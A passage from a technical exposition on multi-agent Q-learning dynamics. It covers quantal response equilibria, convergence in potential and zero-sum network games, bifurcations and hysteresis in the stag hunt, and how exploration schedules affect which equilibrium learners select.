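If the agents' strategies ever stop changing, they do so at a rest point, a state that the Q-learning dynamics leave unchanged. Under those dynamics, the probability of action i grows at the rate

(dx_i/dt)/x_i = r_i − T ln x_i − Σ_j x_j(r_j − T ln x_j).

If an agent gives every action a positive probability, its strategy stays the same only when r_i − T ln x_i equals the same number c for all its actions. Solving for the probability gives x_i = exp((r_i − c)/T). Since the probabilities add up to 1,

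x_i = exp(r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(r_j/T).

This is the softmax rule with expected rewards in place of action values. Once all the strategies stop changing, each action value settles at the expected reward of its action, so the agents' estimates are correct.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Economists were studying such states before anyone derived the equation. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined a quantal response equilibrium as a set of strategies in which each agent responds to its expected rewards with a noisy choice rule and expects the others to do the same. When the rule is softmax, the usual choice, the equilibrium is the condition above. Leonardos and colleagues prove that in any game, the quantal response equilibria are the only rest points at which every action has a positive probability. The equation also has rest points where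 some probabilities are zero, but softmax learners never reach them.

Every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one such equilibrium. If all agents replace their strategies with the softmax of their current expected rewards, the new strategies vary continuously with the old ones. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this update must leave at least one set of strategies unchanged.

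In a Nash equilibrium, an agent uses only its best actions, and it doesn't matter how much worse the others are. In a quantal response equilibrium, the agent uses all its actions, and the size of the loss determines how often it plays the worse ones:

ln(x_i/x_j) = (r_i − r_j)/T.

If an action's expected payoff is g below that of the best action, the agent plays it at most exp(−g/T) times as often as the best one. This ratio vanishes as T falls to zero, so the quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria. McKelvey and Palfrey show that only some Nash equilibria can be approached this way.

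Softmax maximises expected reward plus T times entropy, so a quantal response equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a modified game whose rewards include this entropy bonus. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that agents who train at a fixed temperature converge to a Nash equilibrium of a different game from the one they are playing. The paper is right about where these agents can converge, but whether they converge at all depends on the game.

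### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting pays 1 + x more than cooperating if the other agent cooperates with probability x. When both agents use the same temperature and the same strategy, the equilibrium condition is

x = 1/(1 + exp((1 + x)/T)).

The left side rises with x and the right side falls, so they are equal at exactly one value of x. No formula gives this value, but we can find it by putting a guess into the right side and using the result as the next guess. At T = 1, a first guess of 0.5 gives 0.182, then 0.235, 0.225 and 0.227, where the guesses settle.

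| Temperature | Probability of cooperating | Average reward | Gain from always defecting instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 1.29 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 22.7% | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 33.9% | 1.90 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 46.3% | 2.18 | 0.68 |

The probability of cooperation approaches 0, its value at the Nash equilibrium, as T approaches 0, and it approaches 0.5 as T grows. An agent that explores always lowers its own payoff, and the last column shows how much it would gain if it alone stopped. Both agents still earn more at higher temperatures because each gains more from the other's cooperation than it loses from its own.

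In Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the temperature does not move the equilibrium, because all actions have the same expected reward there.

### Two agents with two actions

Kianercy and Galstyan prove that two agents with two actions each always settle if both explore. In their proof, they treat the agents' log-odds, u and v, as the coordinates of a point in a plane. In the equations for u and v, each agent's payoff difference depends only on the other agent's log-odds, while its exploration term (−T_1 u or −T_2 v) depends only on its own.

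A patch of starting points in the plane moves and changes shape as each point follows these equations. The payoff terms slide parts of the patch sideways or up and down, which changes its shape but not its area, like pushing the top of a deck of cards to one side. The exploration terms squeeze the patch towards the centre in both directions, so its area shrinks at the rate T_1 + T_2. If both agents have T = 0.1, the area halves every 3.5 units of time.

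A repeating cycle would be a closed loop in the plane. No path can cross the loop, so the points inside would stay inside and keep filling the same area, which is impossible if every area shrinks. The log-odds also can't grow without bound, because the pull −Tu outweighs the payoff difference once u is large enough. In a plane, the only remaining possibility is that the agents approach a rest point.

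This argument works only in two dimensions. Describing the strategies of two agents with three actions each takes four log-odds, and in four dimensions a shrinking volume can flatten onto a cycle or a more complicated shape.

Kianercy and Galstyan suspect that Tuyls, 't Hoen and Vanschoenwinkel, whose earlier study conflicts with their result, mistook slow convergence for a cycle. In Matching Pennies, for example, the two could easily be confused.

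### The spiral in Matching Pennies

Close to a rest point, one can replace the curves in the equations with straight lines and read off the behaviour from two numbers called eigenvalues. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which a small deviation grows or shrinks, and an imaginary part means that the deviation also rotates. For two agents with two actions and the same temperature, Kianercy and Galstyan's formula becomes, in the time units used here,

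−T ± √(g_1 g_2 x(1 − x) y(1 − y)),

where g_1 and g_2 measure how strongly each agent's payoff difference responds to the other's strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both are −1. At T = 1, the eigenvalues are −0.82 and −1.18, so the agents return to 22.7% cooperation without oscillating.

In Matching Pennies, the matching agent's payoff difference is 2y − 1 and the other agent's is 1 − 2x, so g_1 = 2 and g_2 = −2. At the equilibrium, x and y are both 1/2, so the expression under the root is −4/16 = −1/4, which makes the eigenvalues −T ± i/2. The strategies therefore spiral inwards. A full turn takes 2π/(1/2) = 4π, or about 12.6 units of time, and multiplies the deviation by exp(−4πT).

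| Temperature | Deviation left after one turn | Turns until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 88% | 37 |

In a plot of a few turns at T = 0.01, the spiral would look much like a closed loop.

The agents at T = 0.01 need about as many updates to settle as those at the higher temperature. A unit of time is T/α updates, and the deviation shrinks at the rate T per unit, so it shrinks at the rate α per update at any temperature. With α = 0.001, reducing a small deviation to 1% of its initial size takes about 4,600 updates of each action value. Colder agents circle faster, so they complete more turns in that time. But the equation describes the agents well only when α is small compared with T, so in practice colder agents need a lower learning rate and therefore more rounds.

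If T is zero, the equation becomes the replicator equation and the agents circle forever. The product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) never changes, because the two agents' effects on its logarithm cancel. If the matching agent starts at 90% heads and its opponent at 50%, the product is 0.0225, and each agent swings between 10% and 90% heads in every cycle. The average over a full cycle is still 50%, since the log-odds u return to their starting value only if the payoff difference 2y − 1 averages zero.

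### Potential games

With more agents or actions, researchers can still prove convergence if some quantity always moves in one direction. In a potential game, there is a single function φ of everyone's actions such that when one agent alone changes its action, its reward changes by the change in φ times a positive weight for that agent. Any game in which all agents receive the same reward is a potential game, with that reward as φ.

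The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a potential game. Let φ be 0 if both agents cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both defect. An agent that switches to defection gains 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, and φ rises by the same amounts. φ is highest when both defect, even though both would do better by cooperating, so it does not measure how well the agents do together.

Matching Pennies has no such function. Starting from two heads, the mismatching agent gains 1 by switching to tails, and the matching agent then gains 1 by doing the same. Each then gains 1 by switching back in the same order, which returns them to two heads. Since φ would have to rise with each switch, it would end higher than it started for the same pair of actions, which is impossible.

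Leonardos and Piliouras prove that softmax learners in a potential game always converge to quantal response equilibria, however many agents there are and even if their temperatures differ. If all the weights are 1, the quantity that rises is

Φ + Σ_k T_k H(x_k),

where Φ is the expected value of φ and H(x_k) is the entropy of agent k's strategy. Each agent raises this sum at a rate equal to the variance of r_i − T ln x_i across its own actions. The sum therefore stops rising only when that quantity is equal for all the actions of every agent, which is the condition for a quantal response equilibrium. Since the sum can't rise forever, the agents must approach such states.

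For the Prisoner's Dilemma at T = 1, the sum is 3.14 when both agents cooperate half the time, 3 when both always defect, and 3.57 at the equilibrium, where both cooperate 22.7% of the time. Agents therefore climb to this equilibrium whether they start by cooperating half the time or by defecting almost always. In games like the stag hunt, the sum can have several peaks, and the agents' starting values affect which one they reach.

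### Zero-sum network games

In a network game, each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours and must use the same action in all of them. The game is zero-sum if all the agents' rewards, multiplied by fixed positive weights w_k, always add up to zero. The weighted rewards in each two-player game need not add up to zero. With more than two agents, a zero-sum network game can have infinitely many Nash equilibria in which the same agent gets different rewards.

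Leonardos and colleagues prove that if every agent explores, the game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium p, and the learners approach it exponentially fast from any starting point. They measure how far a strategy x is from p with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p‖x) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/x_i).

It is zero when the strategies are equal and grows without limit if x almost never uses an action that p uses. If p plays two actions equally often and x splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51. The weighted total over all agents changes at the rate

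(d/dt) Σ_k w_k D(p_k‖x_k) = −Σ_k w_k T_k [D(p_k‖x_k) + D(x_k‖p_k)].

The right side is negative unless every agent is already at p. Because D(x_k‖p_k) is never negative, the total distance falls at least as fast as exp(−T_min t), where T_min is the agents' lowest temperature.

The proof divides the change in each agent's distance into a part due to rewards and a part due to exploration. The reward part for agent k is

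Σ_i (x_ki − p_ki)(r_ki(x) − r_ki(p)),

where r_ki(x) is the expected reward of its action i when the others play x. This part can be positive for one agent, but the weighted sum over all agents is zero. In Matching Pennies, for example, if the matching agent shows heads 90% of the time and its opponent 70%, the reward part is +0.16 for the matching agent and −0.16 for its opponent. The rewards only move distance from one agent to another, and exploration reduces the total.

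With two agents, the cancellation follows directly from the zero-sum condition. With more, the terms combine strategies that the agents don't play together. Leonardos and colleagues therefore use a result by Cai and others that any zero-sum network game has the same rewards as one in which the payoffs on each link add up to a constant and the constants add up to zero.

The identity also explains why the equilibrium is unique. If there were another one, learners who started there would stay there, but by the identity they must move closer to p. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) extends this result to games with several states and a fixed number of stages. It starts at the last stage, which is an ordinary zero-sum network game with one quantal response equilibrium, and works backwards.

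### Why every agent has to explore

An agent with T_k = 0 follows the plain replicator equation. Its term disappears from the right side of the identity, so its own deviation no longer reduces the total distance.

In Matching Pennies, both agents come to rest even if only one of them explores. With one explorer at a temperature T below 1, the real part of the eigenvalues is −T/2, compared with −T when both explore. At T = 0.1, each cycle around the rest point then leaves 53% of the deviation instead of 28%. The explorer's strategy keeps changing the other agent's rewards, so both move towards the rest point. Leonardos and colleagues found the same in simulations of an asymmetric version of the game.

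In a network, this influence may not reach every player. The simplest example is a network of two separate pairs that each play Matching Pennies. If only one pair explores, the other pair's strategies cycle forever.

Influence can also fail to reach everyone in a connected network. Leonardos and colleagues simulated seven agents in a row. Each earned 1 for matching the next agent and 1 for not matching the previous one, and lost 1 for each failure. An extra agent before the first always played heads, and another after the last always played tails. In the Nash equilibria of this game, the odd-numbered agents always play tails. An even-numbered agent then wins against one neighbour and loses to the other whatever it does, so every mixture of heads and tails earns it the same payoff.

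In 100 runs without exploration, the odd-numbered agents always ended up playing tails, while the even-numbered ones stopped at a different mixture each time. When only agents 1, 2 and 3 explored, those three settled on the same strategies in every run, but the strategies of agents 4 and 6 still varied between runs. When all seven explored, every run ended at the same equilibrium. When an even-numbered agent's two actions give it the same reward, only its own exploration moves it towards a particular mixture.

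### Reaching a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games

If exploration continues, the agents usually stop some distance from a Nash equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues suggest lowering the temperatures slowly enough for the learners to stay near the current quantal response equilibrium, which moves towards a Nash equilibrium as the temperatures fall.

Proven convergence rates for this kind of cooling can be very slow. *Convergence of Time-Averaged Mean Field Gradient Descent Dynamics for Continuous Multi-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025) studies a different learning rule with a falling temperature, in games where agents choose from a continuous range. It proves that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium with an error of order (ln ln t)/(ln t) at time t. This expression is 0.19 when t is one million and still 0.12 when t is one trillion.

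Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, avoid temperatures altogether in two-player zero-sum games. They use an older equation named after Brown, von Neumann and Nash:

dx_i/dt = [r_i − r̄]_+ − x_i Σ_j [r_j − r̄]_+.

Here r̄ is the agent's average reward, and [·]_+ replaces negative numbers with zero. Actions with above-average rewards gain probability, even if the agent has never used them, and all actions lose probability in proportion to their current probability. The strategies stop changing only when no action has an above-average reward, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

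In their proof, Zhang and Stella track Γ, half the sum of the squared advantages [r_i − r̄]_+. Γ falls at a rate of at least 2√2 Γ^(3/2), so the possible gain from switching actions shrinks roughly like 1/t. Convergence therefore slows near the equilibrium, whereas exploring Q-learners converge exponentially, though usually to a different point.

Noise is a bigger problem. An action that is no better than average will sometimes look better, and the equation counts those errors but not the ones that make it look worse, so they don't cancel. Zhang and Stella prove that Γ eventually stays below a limit proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, but with two actions and a standard deviation of 0.01, an agent could still gain up to about 0.12 by switching. The equation also requires an estimate of every action's current reward, which an independent learner gets only for the action it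 plays.

In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs that kept changing, Zhang and Stella's method stayed closer to the equilibrium than a replicator equation that pulls each agent towards a reference strategy and updates that reference from time to time. Changing payoffs are hard for any method that must schedule its updates or cooling in advance.

In other methods, called "optimistic", agents predict their next rewards from recent ones. *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025) uses this approach to obtain constant regret in zero-sum games without an entropy term. In a two-player game, constant regret makes average play approach a Nash equilibrium, though the current strategies might not. Zhang and Stella note that proofs for optimistic methods typically assume rewards without noise. Lasting exploration therefore isn't necessary for convergence in zero-sum games, but the alternatives tend to need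 better information than a Q-learner has.

### How well the equilibrium fits human play

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed their equilibrium to explain how people play in experiments. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) compares it with several sets of results. The participants played many rounds, usually with a new partner each time.

| Experiment | Measure | Nash equilibrium | Quantal response equilibrium | Observed |
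|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation | 0% | 22% | 20–25% |
| Battle of the sexes | Choosing the partner's favourite | 25% | 40% | 37% |
| Price setting, weak competition | Average price | 60 | 128 | 121 |
| Price setting, strong competition | Average price | 60 | 78 | 69 |

In the battle of the sexes, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In the price-setting game, two firms choose prices between 60 and 160. The more expensive firm sells 80% as much as its rival under weak competition and 20% as much under strong competition. Undercutting the rival always raises a firm's profit, so the Nash price is 60 in both versions. But under weak competition it raises profit only a little, so noisy players often don't undercut, and one firm's high price makes a high price more profitable for the other.

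The quantal response equilibrium also explains a pattern in an uneven version of Matching Pennies. The row player gets 10 for matching on heads and 2 for matching on tails, while the column player's rewards are symmetric. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses heads half the time, because that keeps the column player indifferent. Real players in the row role choose heads more often. In the quantal response equilibrium at T = 1, the frequency is 89%. The fit isn't always close. For a similar experiment by Jack Ochs, *Doing statistical game theory* reports observed frequencies of 52.7% and 36.6% for the two players, against fitted values of 61.6% and 38.3%.

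One objection is that the temperature T is a free parameter, so it can be chosen to fit any cooperation rate below 50% in the Prisoner's Dilemma defined earlier. For example, T = 0.5 gives 10% cooperation and T = 3.45 gives 40%. Goeree and colleagues concede that the theory has little content in this game unless an experiment varies the payoffs.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, take the objection further. They model noise as a random error that each player adds to the reward of each action, and prove that suitable errors can reproduce any behaviour in any game. This remains true if the errors must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution. Softmax requires both and also fixes the shape of the distribution, so it does rule out some behaviour. But Haile and colleagues point out that researchers typically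 estimate a new T for each version of an experiment. In 2002, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey tested a single error distribution across versions of an auction and rejected it.

In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) replied by restricting the choice rule directly. For example, players must choose an action more often than any action that has a lower expected payoff. These restrictions make the theory testable even without softmax, though its predictions are then less precise.

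The price-setting results are better evidence than those from the Prisoner's Dilemma, because their temperature came from an earlier experiment with a different game. Predictions about the direction of an effect also provide evidence. When any one member of a group can give up some payoff to benefit everyone, the Nash equilibrium implies that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer. In an experiment with groups of 3 to 12, larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. The quantal response equilibrium predicts such a decline for large groups at any fixed temperature, because each member volunteers by mistake at least occasionally.

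Haile and colleagues also mention studies in which the best-fitting noise changed as players gained experience. Q-learning suggests one possible reason. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two learners with T = 1 and equal initial action values cooperate half the time at first and 22.7% of the time in the end. A researcher who assumed they were in equilibrium throughout would infer that their temperature was falling, even though it was constant.

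## Critical temperatures and the choice between equilibria

In games like the stag hunt, softmax learners can have several rest points. Rest points appear or vanish as the temperature changes, so a temporary increase in exploration can permanently change what the agents do.

### Three rest points or one

In the stag hunt defined earlier, stag pays 5y − 2 more than hare if the partner hunts stag with probability y. At a rest point, two hunters with the same temperature must hunt stag equally often. Otherwise, the one who hunted it less would have the keener partner and therefore the stronger reason to hunt it. The rest points are the solutions of

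5x − 2 = T ln(x/(1 − x)),

where x is the probability of hunting stag. As x goes from 0 to 1, the left side is a straight line that rises from −2 to 3. The right side is a curve that climbs steeply near both ends and passes through zero at x = 1/2. A higher temperature stretches the curve vertically. The table shows where the line and the curve cross.

| Temperature | Hare-leaning rest point | Middle rest point | Stag-leaning rest point |
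|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Under 0.001% | 39.1% | Over 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 32.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.7 | 11.7% | 23.4% | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | None | None | 97.3% |
| 2 | None | None | 65.3% |

A rest point is stable if 5x(1 − x) is less than T. At T = 0.5, this quantity is 0.11 at the hare-leaning point and 1.10 at the middle one, so hunters can settle at the first but not at the second.

As T rises, these two points approach each other. They meet when the line is tangent to the curve, where the slopes are equal and T = 5x(1 − x). Solving this together with the first equation gives x ≈ 0.176 and T ≈ 0.7255, at which both sides of the first equation are about −1.12. Above this critical temperature, neither point exists. A change in the number or stability of rest points is called a bifurcation, and one in which a stable and an unstable rest point merge and vanish is a saddle-node bifurcation.

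Suppose two hare hunters have settled at T = 0.5, where each earns 1.98 per round on average. If the temperature rises to 0.8, the only remaining rest point is at 97.3% stag, so they move there. When it returns to 0.5, they stay near stag and end up earning 5.98 each. The outcome therefore depends on the path of the temperature as well as its final value, which is called hysteresis.

The change is permanent. Once both hunters value stag more highly than hare, each hunts stag more than half the time at any temperature. Stag is the better action whenever the partner hunts it more than two-fifths of the time, so new rewards keep its value above that of hare.

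The high temperature also has to last long enough. With α = 0.01, the learning equation implies that the hunters need about 950 updates of each value at T = 0.8, or about 400 at T = 1, before T returns to 0.5 if they are to settle at the stag equilibrium. If only one hunter explores and the other's temperature is close to zero, the explorer's temperature has to exceed 4.9. This is because the partner has no reason to switch to stag until the explorer hunts stag 40% of the time, which the explorer has to do while its partner never hunts stag.

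### A smaller stag

Now reduce the reward for a joint stag from 6 to 4. Both hunters still prefer it to the 2 they get from hunting hare together, but the equation becomes

3x − 2 = T ln(x/(1 − x)).

This time the stag-leaning rest point vanishes. The slopes match when T = 3x(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.878 and T ≈ 0.321. Both sides of the equation are then about 0.634.

Two stag hunters at T = 0.2 hunt stag 99.3% of the time and earn 3.96 each. If the temperature rises to 0.4 for long enough and then returns to 0.2, they almost always hunt hare and earn 2 each. No later change of temperature can bring them back to stag, because both now value hare more highly and so hunt stag no more than half the time, whatever the temperature. Stag is worth hunting only if the partner hunts it at least two-thirds of the time.

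Near the critical temperature, even a small increase can eliminate the rest point where the hunters mostly choose stag. They can rest at 94% stag when T = 0.30, but at T = 0.33 the only rest point is at 0.2% stag.

### Risk dominance

In both versions, hunting stag together is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, the one that is better for both hunters. But the equilibrium that remains as the temperature rises is the risk-dominant one, a concept John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in 1988. Each agent would lose something by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of these two losses is larger. With the large stag, a hunter loses 3 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 2 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the products are 9 and 4, and stag is risk-dominant. With the small stag, the products are 1 and 4, so hare is risk-dominant.

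In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who plays each action with equal probability. Against such a partner, hare earns 2.5, the large stag earns 3 and the small stag earns 2. This advantage is why the rest point on the risk-dominant side survives at every temperature. With the large stag, the left side of the rest-point equation is 0.5 at x = 1/2, while the right side is zero at every temperature, so the line is above the curve there. Near x = 1 the curve is above the line, so the two must cross in between, however high the temperature is. A crossing on the hare side is not guaranteed.

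If the payoff for hunting stag together is exactly 5, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant and the equation is 4x − 2 = T ln(x/(1 − x)). Hunting stag half the time is then a rest point at every temperature. It is stable above T = 1 and unstable below, where two stable rest points gradually branch off. These are at 41% and 59% when T = 0.99 and at 24% and 76% when T = 0.9. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, named after the shape of the branches on a graph. Hunters' behavior doesn't jump as their temperature falls past 1, but tiny differences in their values determine which branch they follow.

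Kianercy and Galstyan find that most coordination games instead have a "discontinuous" pitchfork, in which one branch continues to high temperatures and the other two meet and end. The critical temperature depends on the stag's value as follows.

| Reward for a joint stag | Critical temperature | Rest point that vanishes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | Stag-leaning |
| 4.5 | 0.58 | Stag-leaning |
| 5 | 1.00 | Both merge with the middle one |
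| 5.5 | 0.80 | Hare-leaning |
| 6 | 0.73 | Hare-leaning |
| 7 | 0.64 | Hare-leaning |

On a graph with the stag's reward on one axis and the temperature on the other, the saddle-node bifurcations form two curves that meet in a sharp point, called a cusp bifurcation, at a reward of 5 and T = 1. Reaching the cusp requires setting both the reward and the temperature exactly, whereas changing the temperature alone is enough to cross either curve.

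### When the agents prefer different equilibria

Risk dominance is a less reliable guide when the agents have different payoffs. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (Yang, Piliouras and Basanta, 2017) gives an example in which two agents earn nothing unless they choose the same action. If both choose the first action, agent 1 gets 10 and agent 2 gets 2. If both choose the second, agent 1 gets 5 and agent 2 gets 4. The product of the two agents' payoffs is 20 in both cases, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

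The agents start near the second equilibrium, with agent 1's temperature at 1 and agent 2's at 2. Raising agent 1's temperature to 5 and then returning it to 1 moves them to the first equilibrium, where agent 1 plays the first action 99.7% of the time. If agent 2's temperature had been below 1.44, the agents would have returned to the second equilibrium instead.

As agent 1 cools from a very high temperature, it settles on the equilibrium it prefers if agent 2's temperature is above 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, and on the one agent 2 prefers otherwise. At a very high temperature, agent 1 plays both actions about equally often, so agent 2 expects a payoff 1 higher from its second action. The higher agent 2's temperature, the more often it still plays its first action. Above 1.44, it does so more than a third of the time, which is enough for agent 1 to prefer the first action.

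Differences in the size of the agents' rewards can have the same effect as separate temperatures. Suppose agent 1 gets 60 at the first equilibrium and 40 at the second, while agent 2 gets 1 and 2. The second equilibrium is risk-dominant, because 40 × 2 is more than 60 × 1. Yet if both agents cool slowly from a very high common temperature, they end at the first equilibrium. At T = 10, agent 1 plays the first action 74% of the time, while agent 2 still chooses almost at random. By the time the temperature is low enough for agent 2's small rewards to affect its choices, agent 1 plays the first action often enough to make it the better one for agent 2.

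Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, show that slow cooling need not select the risk-dominant equilibrium. For a choice rule closely related to softmax, they find that slow cooling selects the equilibrium with the larger sum of the square roots of the payoffs. In the example, the sums are 8.7 for the first equilibrium and 7.7 for the second. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, traces the belief that slow cooling always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium to an error in an earlier proof. The proof used a condition stronger than risk dominance, that both agents would choose the same equilibrium against a partner who tosses a coin, and the result is correct under that condition.

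Zhang proves that adding a single action that no sensible agent would use can change which equilibrium the cooling selects, and that a suitable addition can make it select any equilibrium in which each agent would strictly lose by deviating. Softmax learners do try the useless action at high temperatures, so the outcome cannot reliably be predicted from the main actions alone.

Other models of error-prone agents have similar limits. *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (2015) points out that a well-known model by Young always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in symmetric coordination games with two actions, but not always in larger ones. According to *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), the agents' attitudes to risk can also change the selected equilibrium.

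### Temporary taxes

A designer who cannot set the agents' temperatures directly can get the same effect by scaling their rewards. A flat tax that halves an agent's reward acts like doubling its temperature. For the hare hunters at T = 0.5 with the large stag, a tax above 31% removes the hare-leaning rest point. The designer can abolish the tax once the agents hunt stag.

Wolpert, Harré and colleagues (2010), in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games*, studied such taxes on players at a quantal response equilibrium, the kind of state in which softmax learners settle. By raising and then removing a separate tax on each player, they could move both to a better equilibrium. In one game, they found paths along which every small change in the tax rates increased both players' expected payoffs. Players who adjusted their own rates independently did worse than players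 who bargained over each change or followed a regulator.

On other paths, one player loses at first and gains only later, so Wolpert and colleagues suggest compensating that player with a bond that both repay at the end. They also warn that random disturbances can push players past the point where a good equilibrium disappears, and that restoring the old conditions may not bring them back. It may be worth accepting a somewhat lower payoff to stay away from that point. The hunters with the small stag at T = 0.30 are in this position.

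Continued exploration can also raise the agents' total reward. Yang and colleagues describe a game in which agent 2 is almost indifferent between its actions, while agent 1 gains about 1 if agent 2 picks its slightly worse action. At the best Nash equilibrium, their rewards add up to just over 1. If agent 2 explores so much that it chooses at random, the total rises to about 1.5, and agent 2 loses almost nothing. The improvement lasts only while agent 2 keeps exploring.

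### Gains and losses of any size

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that a period of exploration can multiply or divide the agents' payoffs by any factor, depending on the game. They compare agents who keep exploration low throughout with agents who start in the same place but explore heavily for a while. In both cases, exploration eventually falls to zero.

For a loss by a factor of M, they use this game.

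| Own action | Partner plays first | Partner plays second |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2M | 0 |
| Second | 2M − 1 | 2 |

With M = 2, the game is the hunt for the small stag. For any M, the first action pays 3y − 2 more than the second, so the learning equation and the critical temperature of 0.32 stay the same. With M = 50, if agents start near the first equilibrium and their temperature rises above the critical value, their payoffs fall from 100 each to 2 each.

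To construct a game where exploration raises payoffs, Leonardos and Piliouras replace the 0 in the table with 1.5. The first action then pays 1.5y − 0.5 more than the second, which makes the first action's equilibrium risk-dominant. Agents who start near the second equilibrium and raise their temperatures above 0.16 go from earning 2 each to 2M. In both games, only one agent needs to explore, provided it explores enough.

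The factor can be so large because a partner's first action gives an agent a large reward whichever action the agent chooses. Learners respond only to differences in payoff between their own actions, so this reward does not affect what they learn.

The theorem shows that such games exist, but not how common they are or whether exploration helps on average. The factor also depends on where the zero of the payoff scale is set. Adding 100 to every payoff in the game with M = 50 leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged, but the fall becomes 200 to 102, a factor of about 2 instead of 50. The difference is still 98, and it also grows without limit as M increases. The stag hunt itself is a better argument against treating exploration as generally good or bad, because lowering one reward from 6 to 4 turns a gain from exploration into a loss.

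### Schedules for exploring

Leonardos and Piliouras tested two kinds of temperature schedule. An explore-then-exploit schedule starts high and falls steadily to zero. A cyclical schedule starts low, peaks near the middle of the run and then falls to zero.

In the stag hunt, hunting stag together yields 3 and hunting hare together yields 1.5, but the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant. Agents that started near the stag equilibrium ended at the hare equilibrium under every combination of the two schedules. In another game, where one equilibrium was both risk-dominant and better for both agents, every combination led to it.

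The battle of the sexes, in which the agents prefer different equilibria, had no such consistent result. Agent 1 followed the same cyclical schedule in both runs, but the outcome changed when agent 2 used explore-then-exploit instead of a cyclical schedule. This fits the earlier example, in which the effect of raising one agent's temperature depended on how much the other was exploring. Designers who tune each agent's schedule separately could easily miss this interaction.

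Leonardos and Piliouras also simulated a potential game with ten actions per agent. They started 100 runs, one near each pair of actions. Before the temperature peaked, the runs had settled on many different outcomes. At the peak, all of them were playing almost at random, and as the temperature fell they all reached the best outcome, where the potential function φ is 10. When agent 2 explored less, all the runs ended at an outcome where φ is 9.56, including those that had started near the best one.

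In each of the two experiments, heating therefore led all runs to the same equilibrium regardless of where they started, but the schedule determined whether that equilibrium was the best one. In a similar game with ten actions, strong exploration led every run to the best equilibrium, worth 10, while runs with weaker exploration averaged 8.56.

These simulations use expected rewards and many value updates for each change of strategy, so they stay close to the learning equation. They show what the equation predicts in larger games more than how noisy learners behave. Lovett and Fu (2026) provide evidence on noisy learners in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*. They simulated independent Q-learners that choose positions on a line and compete for nearby resources, and they varied each agent's reach, or how far from its position it can compete.

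The theory predicts a pitchfork bifurcation for agents who follow the gradient of their payoffs, in which they stop sharing one central position and spread out as their reach shrinks. The predicted threshold is a reach of 0.189 for three agents and 0.239 for six. The Q-learners, who used softmax selection with some additional random choices, split at about 0.169 and 0.226. Lovett and Fu attribute the gap mainly to the grid of positions available to the learners. This is encouraging evidence that a bifurcation can persist despite noise and limited information, but it doesn't test the critical temperatures calculated above.

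### Several rest points with one Nash equilibrium

Kianercy and Galstyan show that exploration can also create rest points that do not correspond to any Nash equilibrium, unlike the competing rest points discussed so far. In one of their examples, agents 1 and 2 play their first actions with probabilities x and y, respectively. The payoff of agent 1's first action exceeds that of its second by y + 0.1, so agent 1 should always play its first action. For agent 2, the difference is x − 0.8, so its first action is worth playing only if x is greater than 0.8. The only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to play their first action.

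Suppose agent 1 has a temperature of 0.5 and agent 2 a temperature of 0.01. If agent 2 plays its first action, agent 1 plays its own first action 90% of the time, which is often enough for agent 2 to keep doing the same. But if agent 2 plays its second action, agent 1's advantage from its first action is only 0.1. At its high temperature, agent 1 then plays that action just 55% of the time, and agent 2 has no reason to change. Both states are stable. The second exists because agent 1 explores too much for agent 2 to gain by switching, and it disappears if agent 1's temperature falls below about 0.097. If agent 1's temperature rises above about 0.66, the first state, which is near the Nash equilibrium, disappears, and agent 2 ends up playing its second action wherever the agents start.

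Kianercy and Galstyan state that this can happen only if the temperatures differ, but their argument overlooks that a quadratic equation can have two positive solutions. If the first action's payoff advantage is y + 0.01 for agent 1 and x − 0.9 for agent 2, the game again has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both agents play their first action. With both temperatures at 0.05, the agents can settle with agent 1 playing its first action almost always and agent 2 doing so 88% of the time. They can also settle with agent 1 playing its first action 55% of the time and agent 2 only 0.1%. So the agents' starting values can decide where they end up even when a game has a single Nash equilibrium and all agents explore equally.

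## Cycles, chaos and how much exploration prevents them

Learners that keep exploring always settle on fixed strategies in potential games, zero-sum network games, and games between two agents with two actions each. In other games, they may never stop changing their strategies. Whether they settle depends on the payoffs, the temperature, and how many agents affect each other's rewards.

### A cycle with three agents

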